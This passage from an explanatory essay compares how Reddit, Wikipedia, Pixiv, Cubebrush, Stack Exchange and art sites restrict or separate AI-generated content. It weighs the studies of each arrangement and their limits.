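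Artists who already used both sites could have moved some of their posting from Lofter to Graffiti Kingdom, so Lofter's loss may explain part of Graffiti Kingdom's gain. The researchers treat the two events as independent experiments, but their results make such a shift plausible, because creators who posted on several platforms were among those who cut back most on Lofter, along with popular artists and those who disliked AI. Popular artists bring in viewers, so counting uploads probably understates the harm to the site.

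### Reddit communities with and without bans

Volunteers on Reddit write the rules for their own communities, known as subreddits. AIhub's *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (2025) reports that the number of subreddits with AI rules more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024. These rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities.

Shin, Lee and Shin found in a conference paper, *Regulating AI-Generated Content*, that restrictions on AI reduced participation and variety in information-sharing communities and increased both in creative ones. Lee has published figures on a project page that is marked as work in progress and lists Shin, Shin and Oh as co-authors. The study compares 156 communities that adopted bans with 587 matched communities that didn't, over the year before and the year after each ban.

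| Change after a ban | Information communities | Creative communities |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −23.4% | +31.2% |
| Active users | −18.7% | +26.8% |
| Users retained | −15.2% | +22.5% |

These figures are provisional and have no published margins of error. They are also much larger than the effect on Graffiti Kingdom, which is a reason for caution. Moderators may adopt a ban because their community is changing. If a drawing subreddit suddenly becomes popular, both human and AI posts will increase, and its moderators may ban AI to cope. The community would probably have kept growing without the ban. Matching it with similar communities reduces this problem only if they were all growing at the same rate beforehand.

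Information communities could have the opposite problem. Moderators may ban AI after a flood of chatbot answers has begun to drive people away, and the study's estimate of the ban's effect would then include some of the damage that led to it. The opposite results for the two kinds of community are still interesting, because if moderators simply tended to ban AI during growth, both kinds would show gains.

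### Wikipedia's two steps

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have restricted AI text because of its errors. In August 2025 the English-language edition adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion, which can take a week. Typical evidence includes made-up references and phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

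On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and nearly all supported the change.

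Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles has two exceptions. Editors can use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing if it adds no content, and to translate articles from other language editions if they know the original language well enough to check the result. The guidelines also warn against acting on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*.

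The argument for banning AI-generated articles from Wikipedia is that they take much longer to check than to generate. A chatbot can write an article with 20 references in a minute. An editor who spends five minutes on each reference needs an hour and 40 minutes to find out whether they support the text. A ban lets editors delete an obviously AI-generated article without checking its references. It saves less time when the author has removed the obvious signs of AI use, since the editor may have to check the references anyway.

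Wikipedia also tries to stop AI text before contributors publish it. Since September 2026, its editing software has warned contributors to the English edition when they paste text containing hidden traces from the main chatbots, and other editions got the feature in October. The warning does little against someone determined to hide their use of AI, but it could inform people who don't know the rule.

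Researchers could estimate the effect of the March ban by comparing the English edition with large editions whose rules did not change at the same time. The most useful measures would be the number of active editors, the share of newcomers who stay, and the share of references that support the text in a random sample of new articles. The number of deleted articles would be less useful, because it would rise whether editors caught more AI text or people submitted more of it.

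### Separate spaces

Separation lets people publish AI-generated work while limiting how much it competes with human work. The best-known example is Pixiv, which uses a declaration, a filter and separate rankings for AI work. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that Pixiv also prohibited using AI to imitate a particular artist's style and banned AI work completely on Fanbox, a linked site where fans pay artists a subscription. People could therefore share AI work on Pixiv but not earn subscriptions from it on Fanbox.

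Since May 2025, Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art, has accepted AI work only with a label, and it hides labelled listings from its search results and storefronts. Sellers can still send buyers a link to the work.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens to AI-generated work |
|---|---|---|
| Optional filter and separate rankings | Pixiv | Stays in search results unless the user turns on the filter |
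| Hidden listings | Cubebrush | Disappears from search and storefronts |
| Limited exceptions | Newgrounds' art section | Allowed only in a minor role, such as a disclosed AI background behind a hand-drawn character |
| Posting quota | Some subreddits | Limited to, for example, one post per user per week |
| Dedicated community | r/aianimeart on Reddit | Required |

The last two examples come from *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative subreddits. It also describes r/aiArt, an AI art community whose members may not question whether someone made an image with AI. Dedicated communities avoid that argument because everyone who joins expects AI-generated work.

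A quota limits the volume of uploads directly. On Pixiv, newcomers who used AI for illustration uploaded about 15 works a month. A limit of one AI post a week would cut that to about four, while still letting hobbyists share their favourite pictures. But a bulk uploader could open more accounts, so the quota works best where new accounts have little reach.

Hidden listings and bans give creators a strong reason to conceal their use of AI. In the earlier example, a label reduced earnings from a $100 post by 8%. If the platform caught one hidden case in ten, getting caught had to cost the creator $80. Under a ban, an honest creator earns nothing from the post, so getting caught must cost more than $1,000. If the platform hides the listing instead and this removes 95% of its sales, the figure is $950. Separate rankings like Pixiv's need much smaller penalties, because creators who declare AI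 use can still reach viewers.

Kim and colleagues found that Pixiv's separate space for AI work did not stop human illustrators from posting less, though its filter was optional and hard to find. No study has tested what would have happened if Pixiv had hidden AI work by default. After the backlash in March 2023, Lofter promised a separate section for AI-generated content, which could have been such a test, but there is no public sign that it ever opened one.

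Ma and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for question-and-answer sites. A forum could open simple factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, to AI answers and reserve complex or personal ones, such as whether to leave a job, for humans. However, the section open to AI might attract few visitors, because a chatbot can answer simple questions privately in seconds.

### Why bans suit some sites better than others

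People who visit an art site often care who made the work. Someone who commissions a portrait of a character they invented is partly paying for an artist's time and skill. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of communities where people commission digital art, found that members objected mainly to artists misrepresenting the labour involved, and less to the technology. A ban protects something these buyers pay for. Someone with a broken computer program mostly wants a solution that works, and can test it without knowing who wrote it.

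This explanation fits the results from Graffiti Kingdom and the creative subreddits. It fits the non-technical forums on Stack Exchange less well, because people there asked more questions after a ban but waited longer for a satisfactory answer. A ban on such a site can please the people who ask questions while making work harder for those who answer them.

Stack Overflow and art platforms also face different outside competition. A ban on Stack Overflow removes AI answers from the site, but programmers can still use ChatGPT, and many have done so. In *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, which shares an author with Wang and Zheng's paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues expect such sites to become smaller and more specialised as a result. A ban might help by making Stack Overflow clearly different from a chatbot, but it can't bring back people who only wanted a quick answer. Art fans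 can generate pictures elsewhere too, but a generator can't replace an artist they follow and admire.

Social ties may offer similar protection on information sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen suggest that such ties explain why Reddit's developer communities held up better than Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. If so, a programming site might gain more by helping its members get to know one another than by banning AI answers.

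A ban also has to be enforceable, which is easier for art than for short text because artists can submit sketches or draw in front of a witness. Even so, the commission communities disagreed about what counts as AI use, including whether artists may take ideas from a generator, copy a pose from a generated image or use automated brushes. Members judged cases largely by whether human skill and judgement remained central to the work, a sensible test that honest people can still apply differently.

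Cornell researchers interviewed 15 moderators who oversee more than 100 subreddits (Boran, 2026, *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*). The moderators feared that AI content would lower quality, disrupt social life and make their communities harder to govern. Enforcement took a lot of their time, and the clues they used to spot AI posts were unreliable. They had some success when they worked with members to agree on clear norms.

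Volunteers will do this work only if they trust the platform to support them. In June 2023 moderators across Stack Exchange went on strike, partly because the company had restricted their ability to act against suspected AI answers. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) describe the strike in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* as part of wider conflicts between platforms and the communities whose contributions those platforms sell to AI developers. Ma and colleagues' data end two months before the strike, so their results describe a period when moderators could still enforce the bans vigorously.

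### More activity now, better content later?

Post counts are easy to collect, but they can mislead in both directions. On the non-technical Stack Exchange forums, a ban raised the number of questions and lowered the share resolved quickly. For example, a forum that had 100 questions a week, about 20 of them with an accepted answer within eight hours, would have 125 questions after a ban but only 16 quickly accepted answers. It would look busier while fewer people got prompt help. If many of the other questions never get a good answer, some askers may eventually stop coming, which a four-month study would probably miss.

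The quality of posts can also rise as their number falls. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow received fewer easy questions, so the remaining ones required more expertise. Upvotes are a reasonable guide to whether programmers found an answer useful, but they don't measure whether it was correct, and readers may favor longer answers. It would be better to have experts rate a random sample of answers from before and after a ban, without knowing when each was written or whether the forum had a ban.

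A ban's effects on newcomers take longest to show. A site with 1,000 regular contributors that loses 20% of them each year needs 200 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If a ban cuts that number to 150, the site has 950 regulars after one year, a loss that could easily be mistaken for normal variation. It has about 830 after five years and eventually settles at 750. A ban could also attract newcomers to an art site if it persuades young illustrators that it is worth building a following there.

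The existing evidence is too limited to distinguish these paths. The Stack Exchange research by Ma and colleagues covers about four months, the published results for Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom extend to six, and the provisional Reddit study follows communities for a year after a ban. Borwankar and colleagues' finding that Stack Overflow had fewer first-time contributors is the most worrying long-term sign, but ChatGPT, rather than the site's ban, may have caused the decline. Newcomers used to learn programming by answering simple questions on the site, and there are now fewer of those to answer whether or not it allows AI.
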